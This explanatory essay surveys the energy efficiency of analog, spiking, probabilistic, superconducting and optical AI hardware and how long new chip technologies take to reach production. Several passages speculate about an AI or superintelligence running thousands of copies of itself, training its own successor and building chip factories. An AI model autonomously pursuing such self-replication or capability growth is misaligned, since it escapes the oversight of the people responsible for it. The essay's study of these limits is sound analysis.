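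When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so for a single user the chip uses each fetched weight for only one multiplication. *TADA* (2026), which presents a tool for estimating accelerator performance, notes that arithmetic usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory often limits how fast it writes an answer.

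Neural networks also tolerate errors in individual numbers. If each of 1,000 similar products has a random error of 10%, most of the errors cancel and the sum is off by about 0.3%. Errors that push every product in the same direction do not cancel, so a slow drift of all the weights can do more harm than larger random errors. Networks can also learn to work with low-precision numbers. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, retrained an 8-billion-parameter language model to run with 4-bit weights on IBM's NorthPole chip. The retrained model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the 16-bit original. The retraining took two weeks on eight H100 chips.

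### Multiplying with electric currents

An analog crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a memory device at every crossing. It multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix in five steps.

1. The operator programs the weights. Each device's conductance, which measures how easily current passes through it, represents one weight.
2. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, one on each row.
3. Each device multiplies. By Ohm's law, the current through it equals its conductance times the voltage. A device of 10 microsiemens at 0.2 volts passes 2 microamperes.
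4. Each column adds. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current leaving a wire equals the sum of the currents entering it. If a second device, of 30 microsiemens at 0.1 volts, passes 3 microamperes into the same column, the column carries 5.
5. A circuit called an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures each column's current and turns it into a digital number for the next layer.

All the columns work at once. An array with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications in one go, and no weight moves.

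A conductance cannot be negative, so real chips use at least two devices for each weight and subtract one current from another. Many devices follow Ohm's law only roughly, so some chips represent the input by the length of a fixed-voltage pulse.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent accelerator from IBM and Micron that stores its weights in flash memory, the stacked cells found in solid-state drives. Each cell has one of 16 conductances. The flash is bonded to a logic chip with 2,048 converters, each of which measures a column's current by counting how many times it fills a small capacitor. The whole multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds.

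### Energy and precision

A device with conductance G uses energy GV²t when a voltage V is applied across it for a time t. The 10-microsiemens device above would use 40 femtojoules in 100 nanoseconds. The Maia 200 uses about 300 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. Smaller conductances and shorter pulses save energy but weaken the signal.

The chip also uses energy to drive the rows and convert the results to digital form. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation. A network that stayed analog throughout would need converters only at the end, but its signals would have to remain usable despite noise from every layer.

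Thermal noise makes precision expensive. The voltage on a capacitor C fluctuates by about √(kT/C). A signal of b bits divides the voltage range V into 2ᵇ steps, and rounding to the nearest step causes a typical error of one step divided by √12. To keep the noise no larger than this, the circuit needs

CV² ≥ 12 × 4ᵇ × kT

At room temperature, the minimum energy for analog arithmetic is 0.013 femtojoules at 4 bits, 3.3 at 8 bits and 830 at 12 bits. Each extra bit quadruples this energy, as in Cannell's estimate for an analog synapse. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore raises the analog minimum 256-fold, while a digital multiplier needs only about four times as much energy. This makes analog arithmetic most attractive at low precision.

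An array spreads the energy of each conversion across all its rows. With 512 rows, a conversion that takes 1 picojoule adds only about 2 femtojoules per multiplication. But an exact sum has more bits than the numbers that go into it. For 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, it takes about 21 bits, and designers settle for far fewer. *MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 512-row array whose converters output at most 11 bits.

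### Noise and drift

No two analog memory devices are quite alike, and programming them is imprecise, so the weights on a chip differ from the intended ones. The weights may also drift during use. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that engineers have to train, or at least adjust, a network for each analog chip, and perhaps recalibrate it later, instead of training it once and copying its weights between chips. Digital models need none of this, but an AI that wanted to run thousands of copies of itself on analog chips would have to adjust each copy.

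Narayanan and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 11 million weights that classifies small photographs. With 10 categories, its accuracy was 96.39% in software and 95.96% on the flash chip. With 100 categories, it was 79.8% in software and 76.57% on the chip. The chip ran only the layers with stored weights, and a conventional computer did the rest.

Errors in analog hardware also affect language models. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept a model's main weights fixed on the arrays and trained a small set of additional weights to compensate for these errors. This method improved models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it avoids retraining the whole model.

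### What the arrays achieve

In 2023 IBM published two analog chips that stored weights in phase-change memory, which uses a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. The larger chip held 8.5 million weights, at about 66,000 per square millimetre. The flash chip that followed fits 4.8 million per square millimetre. MEGATRON also uses phase-change memory, but in a denser form that STMicroelectronics makes on a 28-nanometre process.

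Digital in-memory chips avoid analog errors. They place small multipliers and adders inside an array of SRAM, a fast memory made of ordinary transistors. *TADA* explains that the chips' integer arithmetic stays exact.

The table gives efficiencies in trillions of operations per joule, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Except in the first row, the figures cover only the arrays and their supporting circuits, not the rest of the computer.

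| Hardware | Bits (inputs × weights) | Trillion operations per joule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200, whole chip at peak | 8 × 8 | 6.7 | Microsoft |
| IBM phase-change chips of 2023 | 8 × 3 to 4 | 9.8 and 20 | Narayanan and colleagues |
| IBM–Micron flash chip | 8 × 3 | 4.2 | Narayanan and colleagues |
| MEGATRON, single lists of inputs | 8 × 4 | 18.9 | Nadalini and colleagues |
| MEGATRON, continuous stream of inputs | 8 × 4 | 57.5 | Nadalini and colleagues |
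| Digital SRAM array of 2026 | 8 × 8 | 62.8 | Narayanan and colleagues |

The flash chip's advance is in capacity. It performs fewer operations per joule than the Maia 200, and with less precision, though its logic is made with a much older process.

MEGATRON's two figures imply the same power, about 46 milliwatts. With single lists of inputs, the array does only a third as much work for that power, presumably because it is idle while data arrive. A language model writing for one user supplies its inputs this way. The chip's digital cores reach at most 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but they are programmable, so the gap between them and the array overstates what analog arithmetic alone contributes.

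The digital array uses exact 8-bit arithmetic and is more efficient than every analog array in the table. It is about nine times as efficient as the Maia 200, but it holds only 131,000 weights, and its efficiency figure excludes the energy used to load them.

*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) gives a larger ratio, comparing an analog SRAM array with a digital multiplier, both from 28-nanometre processes and at 0.8 volts. The array performs 127.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and the multiplier 5.1 trillion, a 25-fold difference. However, the array's figure is converted from a one-bit figure, and neither includes the energy used by the rest of a chip.

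### What whole systems achieve

EnCharge AI's EN100 is a commercial analog accelerator. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) gives its specifications as 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 8.5 watts, or 24 trillion per joule, 3.5 times the Maia 200's figure. A larger card performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 40 watts, but it reads its external memory at only 272 gigabytes per second. It would have to use each byte it fetched about 3,700 times to stay fully busy, compared with about 700 times for the Maia 200. The EnCharge figures are the company's specifications, not independent measurements.

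NorthPole is digital and keeps all the weights in memory beside its arithmetic circuits. DeBole and colleagues built a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that can perform 6e16 8-bit operations per second on about 30 kilowatts, or 2 trillion per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin site reaches 7 trillion per joule. NorthPole's 12-nanometre process and the equipment around the chips both explain part of the difference. When 84 cards ran the 8-billion-parameter model for 28 users, the system drew 10 kilowatts and wrote about 10,300 tokens per second, or roughly 1 joule per token. The system's six servers would have drawn 3.7 of those 10 kilowatts even when idle.

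Dong and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure, 123 millijoules per token, for their language-model accelerator, which stacks memory on digital logic. It was running a model with 7 billion parameters and 4-bit weights. The figure includes an allowance for external memory but not for a server, and it comes from a four-chip system that generates 18 tokens per second.

Nadalini and colleagues used their measurements and a model of the external memory to estimate what an enlarged MEGATRON would save on one layer of a language model with 135 million parameters. Their baseline was MEGATRON's own digital cores, which are less efficient than a current AI accelerator. While the language model read a prompt, the array did the multiplications by fixed weights about 60 times faster, but the whole layer ran only 2.5 times faster, with a similar saving in energy. While it generated text, energy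 use fell about 10.5-fold, because the baseline had to fetch every weight from external memory.

### Spiking chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate how neurons communicate. A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The chip computes only when a pulse arrives. It also adds weights instead of multiplying by them, because a pulse is either present or absent. A single pulse carries little information, so many networks represent a number by counting pulses over several time steps. Seven steps allow eight different counts, as many values as 3 bits can represent.

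This saves energy only if most neurons stay silent most of the time. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues, who compared spiking networks with ordinary low-precision networks that represent the same range of values. The spiking networks used less energy only under strict conditions, such as spike rates below 6.4% and windows of 5 to 10 time steps. Data movement largely determines which kind of network uses less energy. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) points out that fetching weights and passing on results often uses most of a network's energy, and a chip that sends many pulses has to do both repeatedly. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary low-precision one, but more in total when memory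 was included.

Results on Intel's Loihi 2 chip (2021) depend heavily on the task. *All On-Board* (2026) trained it, with 8-bit weights, to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using over 1,000 times less energy than a conventional processor needed for equally successful training. The task is so small that a large processor wastes most of its capacity on it.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter language model that replaces matrix multiplications with additions. They ran one block of it on the chip and estimated that the full model would need 405 millijoules per token when generating text. Transformers of similar size used about twice as much on a small NVIDIA Jetson computer, and the same model used about 25 times as much on an H100. The conventional chips ran at 16-bit precision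 and served a single user, which uses a large GPU inefficiently. When the H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt with this model, it needed only 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 on Loihi 2. The H100's energy per token differed by a factor of about 10,000 between generating text and processing the prompt, far more than the two chips differed on either task.

### Chips that use noise

Some AI methods need large numbers of random samples. A diffusion image generator, for example, starts from random noise and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner picture. A digital chip must calculate random-looking numbers. A probabilistic chip can use p-bits, which are circuits that flip between 0 and 1 at random, with odds that depend on their neighbours. The connections between p-bits give every pattern of 0s and 1s an energy, and the network visits low-energy patterns most often. Reading the p-bits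 at intervals produces the samples. Thermodynamic computing is a broader name for hardware that uses physical randomness to compute.

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports measurements on a machine made of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The machine searched for low-energy arrangements of a million interacting p-bits and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU to reach the same quality of solution. A dedicated chip should do better, but the search does not involve running a neural network, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

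Claims about AI are much larger and are supported by less evidence. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer could recognise a handwritten digit with about 1e5 kT, more than 10 million times less energy than a digital chip needs. Nobody has built this computer. At room temperature, 1e5 kT is 0.4 femtojoules, which is enough to charge and discharge about 3 micrometres of chip wire at 0.8 volts, so sending the answer off the chip would take far more energy.

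Extropic (2026) has shipped a desktop machine built around its X0 chip to early users, but its claim of efficiency "several orders of magnitude" above GPUs is about a different design, a "Z1-like chip". Normal Computing has designed a chip, CN101, that solves systems of linear equations and draws random samples. ARIA presented CN101 in March in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), and Normal Computing plans a successor for video generation in late 2027 or early 2028. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which a Normal Computing researcher co-wrote, describes the efficiency advantage of thermodynamic computers as a hypothesis.

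A perfect sampler would also leave much of the work to other hardware. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a GPU runs the neural network at every step, and the p-bits only draw the samples.

### Obstacles for large language models

An in-memory chip works best when it holds the whole model, and the largest models have trillions of weights. At the density of IBM's 2023 chips, a trillion weights would fill about 19,000 chips the size of NorthPole (800 square millimetres). At the density of the flash chip, they would fill about 260. The flash chip is denser because it stacks 48 usable layers of cells, but each array can use only one layer at a time. NorthPole, with its bulkier SRAM, needs 440 cards in two racks for a model with 120 billion parameters. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026)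 found that earlier evaluations of analog hardware on language models had stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Training is harder because it changes the weights at every step. Ulmann and colleagues note that writing to resistive memory takes a lot of energy and gradually wears out the devices. Backpropagation, the standard training method, also sends error signals backwards through the network, and mismatched analog devices distort them. Doing that part digitally would again require converters between all the layers. An alternative called equilibrium propagation lets the circuit settle twice, the second time with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. It then adjusts each weight according to how the voltage across that weight's device differed between the two. A chip that cannot train models is still valuable, because running finished models can account for more than 90% of the energy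 that AI uses at scale. But an AI that wanted to train its own successor would have to use mostly conventional chips.

Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, causes a different problem. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. To write the next token, it multiplies a third list, the query, by all the stored keys, and uses the results to combine the values. These are matrix multiplications too, but both factors depend on the text, so an array would need new contents for every token. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) points out that the stored entries also pick up noise both when the chip writes them and when it reads them.

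Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, judged flash-like memories too slow, too power-hungry and too fragile for computing attention. They designed an array of gain cells, which store each value as charge on a capacitor and can be rewritten in nanoseconds. In simulation, the design used 40,000 times less energy than a Jetson Nano and 90,000 times less than an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. These figures cover only attention, and they compare a simulated circuit using 3-bit keys and values with real GPUs processing one text at a time. The adapted model, based on the small GPT-2, nearly matched the original on most tests, but its score fell from 32.6% to 27.9% on one that requires predicting the last word of a passage.

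The gain cells also take up a lot of space. One attention head covering 1,024 tokens would take 0.5 square millimetres. Leroux and colleagues put the KV cache of Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, at 8 gigabits for a single user. If each value in the cache takes 16 bits, the gain cells and circuits needed to hold it would fill about 1,900 square millimetres, more than the area of two NorthPole chips.

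### The gain within reach

Suppose multiplying by fixed weights, including fetching them, accounts for 70 to 90% of a system's energy use, and new arrays make this part 25 times more efficient. The whole system then becomes only 3 to 7 times more efficient, because everything else uses as much energy as before. This agrees fairly well with the 3.5-fold advantage in EnCharge's specifications. The gain could be larger for a system that generates text for one user at a time, because it uses so much of its energy to fetch weights, and smaller for a busy data centre.

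A reasonable estimate is therefore that these accelerators could run trained models at 4 to 8 bits with 2 to 10 times the efficiency of the best chips of 2026, or 0.3 to 1 order of magnitude more. This range is a judgement, since nobody has published a measurement of a frontier model on such hardware. The efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, so ordinary progress would take about seven years to produce a tenfold gain.

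This route is the closest to widespread use because it relies on transistors and memories that factories already make in large numbers, and some companies already offer the chips. The gain is small because, apart from the arithmetic inside the array, the chip is still ordinary CMOS, which loses the energy of every signal it sends along a wire. Conventional chips have also achieved part of this gain by moving to 4-bit arithmetic, which exploits the same tolerance for error as analog computing does.

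## Other devices proposed to replace the CMOS transistor

In-memory chips rearrange CMOS circuits but keep the transistor. Engineers have also spent decades looking for a better switch to replace it. Much of this work aims to lower the supply voltage, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage and CMOS voltage has almost stopped falling.

### The 60-millivolt limit

In a transistor, electrons flow from a terminal called the source into a channel by crossing an energy barrier, which the gate voltage lowers. Below the threshold voltage, there is a limit to how sharply the current can rise as the gate voltage changes.

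1. Only electrons with enough thermal energy cross the barrier. For a barrier of height E, their share is proportional to e^(−E/kT).
2. Raising the gate voltage by V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. The current therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(qV/kT).
3. This factor reaches 10 when V = (kT/q) × ln 10. At 300 kelvin, that is 25.9 millivolts × 2.3, or about 60 millivolts.

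An ideal transistor thus needs 240 millivolts to change its current 10,000-fold and 360 millivolts to change it a millionfold. It needs additional voltage above the threshold to switch quickly. Cooling the chip to 77 kelvin would reduce the limit to 15 millivolts per tenfold change in current, but even a perfect refrigerator would use 2.9 joules for every joule of heat it removed. Halving the supply voltage would save barely enough energy to offset that.

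A steeper switch that worked at room temperature would not need a refrigerator. If it allowed the supply voltage to fall from 0.7 to 0.2 volts, switching energy would fall about 12-fold. Most of this gain is already included in the 200-fold limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS, because they considered voltages as low as 0.1 volts.

### Steeper switches

A tunnelling transistor sends electrons through a barrier instead of over it, which quantum mechanics allows if the barrier is thin. The electrons pass from filled energy levels in the source to empty levels in the channel. The gate voltage shifts one set of levels relative to the other, and when the two sets no longer overlap, the current should stop abruptly.

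Simulations typically predict a tenfold change in current for every 20 to 30 millivolts. Real devices perform much worse, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Beyond CMOS* (2023), the chip industry's survey of possible successors. The steepest device measured needed about 20 millivolts, but only at a current of 0.1 picoamperes per micrometre of width, and the result rests on a few data points. A more practical nanowire device reached 48 millivolts. It stayed steeper than the thermal limit up to 0.31 microamperes per micrometre, but even low-power chips need 1 to 10. Crystal defects and added impurities blur the edges of the energy levels, so a useful device would need purer and more regular crystals than anyone has yet made.

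A negative-capacitance transistor keeps the thermal barrier but adds a ferroelectric layer to the gate. The layer's electric polarisation shifts as the gate voltage rises, which makes the voltage at the channel rise by more than the voltage at the gate. The manufacturer GlobalFoundries put such layers into its 14-nanometre transistors and ran test circuits at gigahertz speeds with less leakage and lower power. The obstacle is the time the polarisation takes to change, for which *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) allows an extra 10 picoseconds. A 4-gigahertz processor that passes signals through 20 gates per clock tick has about 12 picoseconds for each gate, so the extra delay would nearly halve its speed.

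Tiny mechanical relays are not subject to the limit. A voltage pulls a movable electrode into contact with another, and when they separate, no current crosses the gap. One relay switched with 10 millivolts and used 23 attojoules per cycle, although it needed a constant second voltage to hold it near the switching point. But relays are slow, and their contacts wear, stick and oxidise. The best endurance IEEE reports is a billion cycles, which a 1-gigahertz processor would use up in one second. Engineers project 1e16 cycles at lower voltages, which would last about four months at that speed.

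### Thinner channels

As transistors shrink, the gate loses control of the deeper parts of the channel, and current leaks through them. A channel about a nanometre thick would prevent this and allow shorter transistors that work well at lower voltages, but it would not remove the 60-millivolt limit.

Carbon nanotubes are the right thickness for a transistor channel, and electrons can cross a short one almost without scattering. Researchers have made nanotube transistors with 9-nanometre channels, logic circuits that run at 0.4 volts and a simple computer with 178 transistors. But it is difficult to make nanotubes uniform, and some are metallic and cannot be switched off. The target is an array with more than 125 tubes per micrometre, of which 99.9999% are semiconducting. Even at that purity, a chip with 100 billion transistors and one tube in each would contain 100,000 metallic tubes, which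 designers would have to remove or work around.

Sheets of molybdenum disulphide and related materials can be less than a nanometre thick. The first transistor made from a single layer carried 100 million times as much current when on as when off, and it needed a 74-millivolt change in gate voltage to change the current tenfold. With bismuth contacts, similar devices have carried about a milliampere per micrometre of width at 1 volt. Manufacturers would still have to grow uniform sheets over large areas and make good n-type and p-type transistors, preferably from the same material. Most test circuits so far contain only n-type transistors.

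### Magnetic logic

Spintronic devices represent a bit by the direction of a small magnet. A current of electrons whose spins point the same way can flip the magnet, and in some materials a voltage can too. The magnet keeps its state without power, which makes it useful for memory, and manufacturers already sell magnetic memory chips.

Magnetic devices have been harder to use for logic, because a magnet flips slowly and driving it with a current heats the wires. Controlling the magnet with a voltage avoids much of the heating, but the surrounding circuit may still need ordinary transistors. In CoMET, one such design, the CMOS transistors use most of the energy. Spin transistors, which would combine a magnet and a transistor, are less advanced. IEEE notes that nobody has demonstrated their full operation, and experiments in which a gate voltage controlled the electrons' spins worked only below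 40 kelvin.

### Superconducting logic

The switch in a superconducting circuit is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current exceeds a critical value, the junction briefly develops a voltage and lets through one quantum of magnetic flux, 2.07e-15 webers. The energy lost is roughly the critical current times this quantum, or 1e-19 joules for a critical current of 50 microamperes.

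*Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026) gives the same energy per switching event, at clock rates of tens to hundreds of gigahertz. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (2019) cites a consistent measurement from a circuit family called RQL, which used 0.626 nanowatts per junction at 6.21 gigahertz, or 1e-19 joules per cycle. Such clock rates would speed up reasoning that has to proceed one step at a time, even if the circuits saved no energy.

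The adiabatic quantum-flux parametron (AQFP) loses less energy by switching gradually. It stores a bit as the direction of a current in a small loop, and works much like the bead memory that Bérut and colleagues tested.

1. The loop starts with a single low-energy state, with no preferred direction.
2. An input current tilts the energy landscape slightly to one side.
3. An alternating current, which serves as both clock and power supply, slowly splits the single state into two with a barrier between them. The loop settles on the side that the input favours.
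4. The next gate reads the direction of the current.
5. The clock lowers the barrier again and recovers most of the energy.

An adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) gate loses about 1e-20 joules at 5 gigahertz. An experimental 8-bit adder lost 1.4e-21 joules per junction (24 kT at 4.2 kelvin).

These figures exclude the energy used for refrigeration. Removing one watt of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 watts in theory, but real refrigerators need several hundred, and small ones often need more than 1,000. The table assumes 400 watts, which is reasonable for a large plant, and 1,000 gate operations per 8-bit FLOP, as for the mechanical computers.

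| Logic family | Energy per gate at 4 K | With cooling | FLOP per joule | Gain over Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQL, if each gate switched one junction | 1e-19 J | 4e-17 J | 2.5e13 | 4 |
| AQFP at 5 GHz | 1e-20 J | 4e-18 J | 2.5e14 | 37 |
| Reversible version of AQFP at 20 MHz, simulated | 1.2e-23 J | 4.6e-21 J | 2.2e17 | 32,000 |

The gains are upper limits, because the Maia 200's figure covers its whole chip and the others cover only gates. If an RQL gate switched ten junctions, it would do worse than the Maia 200. This fits the view in *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) that only AQFP circuits can be "truly energy efficient". If cooling takes 1,000 watts per watt of heat removed, the AQFP gain drops from 37 to 15. The last row comes from simulations of a reversible adder that loses less than kT at 4.2 kelvin. It runs 250 times slower than the AQFP gate, so the same output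 would take 250 times as many circuits.

Published comparisons are far more favourable. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) cites an advantage of seven orders of magnitude, including cooling, but for one small algorithm and against an FPGA, which uses more energy than a dedicated chip. *A Life-Cycle Energy and Inventory Analysis of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Circuits* (2023) finds an advantage of four orders of magnitude over a CMOS processor during use, including cooling. This shrinks to a little over 200-fold when manufacturing energy is included, because making and assembling an AQFP processor takes roughly 10 to 15 times as much energy as a CMOS one. AI accelerators would be harder to beat than either the FPGA or the CMOS processor.

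Size is the more immediate obstacle. According to the Superconductivity News Forum (2024), the main AQFP microprocessor has 21,460 junctions. *Characterization of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametrons in the MIT LL SFQ5ee+ Process* (2024) describes it as a 4-bit machine. The largest superconducting circuit of any kind, a D-Wave quantum processor, has 1.03 million junctions in 71 square millimetres. Matching the Maia 200's 8-bit rate at 5 gigahertz would take a billion AQFP gates. With two junctions per gate, they would cover 0.14 square metres at D-Wave's density, about the area of 170 NorthPole chips. Packing junctions more tightly causes another problem, because dense circuits trap stray magnetic flux as they cool, and the flux disturbs them.

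At two junctions per bit, a million junctions could also store only about 60 kilobytes, so a large model's weights would have to stay in another kind of memory. Fetching them would use energy that is not included in the table.

### Light and quantum states

An optical processor can multiply by splitting a beam of light. A device called an interferometer sends a chosen fraction of the light to one output, and that fraction represents a weight. A mesh of interferometers multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix as the light passes through it, and detectors measure the results.

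Multiplying with light takes very little energy. Photons arrive at random, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 65,000 of them, or 8 femtojoules of infrared light. That energy is shared across 512 inputs, so each multiplication uses less than 0.02 femtojoules, compared with 300 for a multiplication and addition on the Maia 200. But the processor also has to turn electrical inputs into light and the results back into digital numbers. As in the analog arrays, a converter adds about 2 femtojoules per multiplication, over a hundred times as much as the light, and lasers and modulators add more.

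Optical parts are also large, because they have to guide waves more than a micrometre long. If an interferometer took up only 10 by 10 micrometres, an 800-square-millimetre chip would hold 8 million weights, so a large model would have to reload weights constantly from electronic memory. General logic is harder still, because light beams hardly affect one another, so one cannot easily switch another. Light is more promising as a replacement for long wires, the use that Miller analysed.

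Quantum computers are specialised in a different way. Their qubits can hold a combination of many values at once, but a measurement returns only one result, so an algorithm gains an advantage only if it makes the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. They know of no comparable advantage for the matrix multiplications in a neural network, where loading billions of weights and reading out long lists of results would take much of the time. Error correction also needs many physical qubits for each reliable one.

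### How the candidates compare

Inventors tend to choose assumptions that favour their own device. In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, Nikonov and Young (2013) applied the same formulas to 13 candidates and two versions of CMOS to estimate the area, speed and energy of an inverter, a NAND gate and a 32-bit adder. Eight candidates were magnetic, three were tunnelling transistors and two used graphene in other ways. Candidates had to operate at room temperature, and superconducting logic was not among them.

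The comparison was generous to the new devices because it assumed that every device would work as intended. One graphene device relied on electrons pairing with the gaps left by missing electrons, and on those pairs condensing into a shared quantum state. Its inventors expected this to happen above room temperature, but later calculations put the temperature far below 1 kelvin.

Later rounds used a larger circuit, a 32-bit arithmetic unit, and also compared devices by their energy-delay product, the energy of an operation multiplied by the time it takes. A slower device can do better on this measure if it saves enough energy.

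- On energy, IEEE finds that many candidates might beat CMOS at the level of single gates. In the arithmetic unit, Pan and Naeemi report, most use more energy than CMOS.
- On speed, most are slower.
- On the product of the two, only a few come out ahead, mainly tunnelling transistors and by a limited margin. Magnetic devices are worse by orders of magnitude.

Few, if any, of the proposed devices beat CMOS on both energy and speed. Most of their performance figures come from simulations, and the tunnelling transistors that perform best in simulations have carried much less current in experiments. Magnetic devices do much better in circuits that imitate networks of neurons, where one magnet can do the job of several transistors. IEEE concludes that none of the candidates is likely to replace CMOS entirely, though some could assist it in special-purpose accelerators.

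### Missing gains or a slow search

CMOS has also kept improving while its rivals developed. Das recalls in *ITRS Assessment and Benchmarking of Emerging Logic Devices* that the industry expected in its 2003 roadmap to need new technologies to reach the 22-nanometre generation. Ten years later, 22-nanometre CMOS was on sale. Manufacturers are now working on stacking the n-type and p-type transistors, with either one on top, and EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* lists a 101-stage test circuit of this kind from the chipmaker TSMC.

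The alternatives may have a poor record because there is little improvement to find. This explanation is convincing for room-temperature switches that throw away the energy of each bit, which Frank expected never to be much better than the best CMOS. Even a perfect tunnelling transistor might reduce energy use by only a factor of ten or so. A superintelligence could not get much more out of such a device by designing it better.

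The other explanation is that people have searched slowly. Many of the obstacles are defects, impurities and poor contacts, which are manufacturing problems, not physical limits. IEEE describes progress on nanotubes as steady and sees no fundamental barrier. Commercial incentives may also have slowed the search. The roadmap estimates that an accelerator built from a new device would have to perform about ten times better than its CMOS version to be worthwhile, so companies had reason to ignore devices expected to be only three times better. An AI could examine far more materials and designs than the few dozen in the benchmarks. It would still have to make and test samples, because simulations of tunnelling transistors have repeatedly predicted better performance than the devices achieved.

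A slow search explains more of why reversible superconducting logic has not replaced CMOS. Its potential gain is thousands of times larger than a steeper transistor's, and its basic gates already work. But experimental reversible circuits are still only about as complex as 8-bit adders, and the 32,000-fold figure depends on running billions of such gates at a small fraction of the speed of present chips.

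## How long the step from design to mass production would take

Chip makers took between 6 and about 40 years to bring four technologies from first demonstration to volume production. A superintelligence could do the thinking for this work far faster than people can, but furnaces, deliveries and endurance tests would not speed up as much. The delay therefore depends mostly on how many physical steps it could avoid or run at the same time.

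### Six stages

| Stage | What more thought can shorten | What waits on matter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the device | Choosing candidates, inventing better algorithms | Running the calculations on existing chips |
| Make one device | Planning experiments, interpreting results | Preparing samples, operating and repairing equipment |
| Make it reliable | Finding the causes of failure | Wear and ageing, which tests can accelerate only so far |
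| Build the tools | Designing the machines | Making, assembling and aligning precise parts |
| Build the factory | Layout, ordering, scheduling | Construction, power and water supply, installing tools |
| Raise the yield | Tracing defects to their causes | Sending new batches through the factory |

These stages can overlap. Companies already order tools before a new process works properly. An AI that cared more about time than money could even build the factory while the device was still failing its tests, at the risk of having to tear some of it out.

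Reliability tests typically run for 1,000 hours (six weeks). Engineers cannot wait five years to learn whether a chip will last that long, so they run samples at high temperature and raised voltage and calculate the lifetime under normal conditions. The calculation works because engineers have learned from decades of failed chips how heat speeds up each kind of damage. Nobody has such a record for molecular joints, so a test at the wrong temperature could cause damage that never happens in use, or miss damage that does.

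Yield is the share of finished chips that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has a yield of about e^(−AD). For a large chip of 8 square centimetres, one defect per square centimetre gives a yield of 0.03%, and 0.1 gives 45%. Engineers reduce D by processing wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips), locating the defects and changing a manufacturing step. They can check a few steps in isolation within days, but some faults appear only after a wafer has been through the whole sequence.

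### How long earlier technologies took

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked flash memory | 2007, Toshiba | 2013, Samsung | 6 |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989, Hitachi | 2011, Intel | 22 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986, NTT | 2018–2019, Samsung and TSMC | about 33 |
| Phase-change memory | 1970, Energy Conversion Devices and Intel | around 2010, Samsung and others | about 40 |

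In a fin-shaped transistor, the channel stands up from the surface and the gate wraps around three of its sides, which reduces leakage. Manufacturers had no need for fins until the 2000s because flat transistors kept improving, so much of the 22-year delay had little to do with technical difficulty. A group at Berkeley developed the modern version in the late 1990s, about 12 years before Intel put it into production.

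Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Early light sources were far too weak to expose wafers at a useful rate, and engineers spent years increasing their power. In this case the industry badly wanted the technology and spent billions on it, so the delay is better evidence of how long hard engineering takes.

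Stacked flash reached mass production quickly because it used familiar materials and adapted existing tools. Of the proposed substrates, in-memory chips and adiabatic CMOS resemble it most. Rod logic would need new materials, new tools and a new kind of factory.

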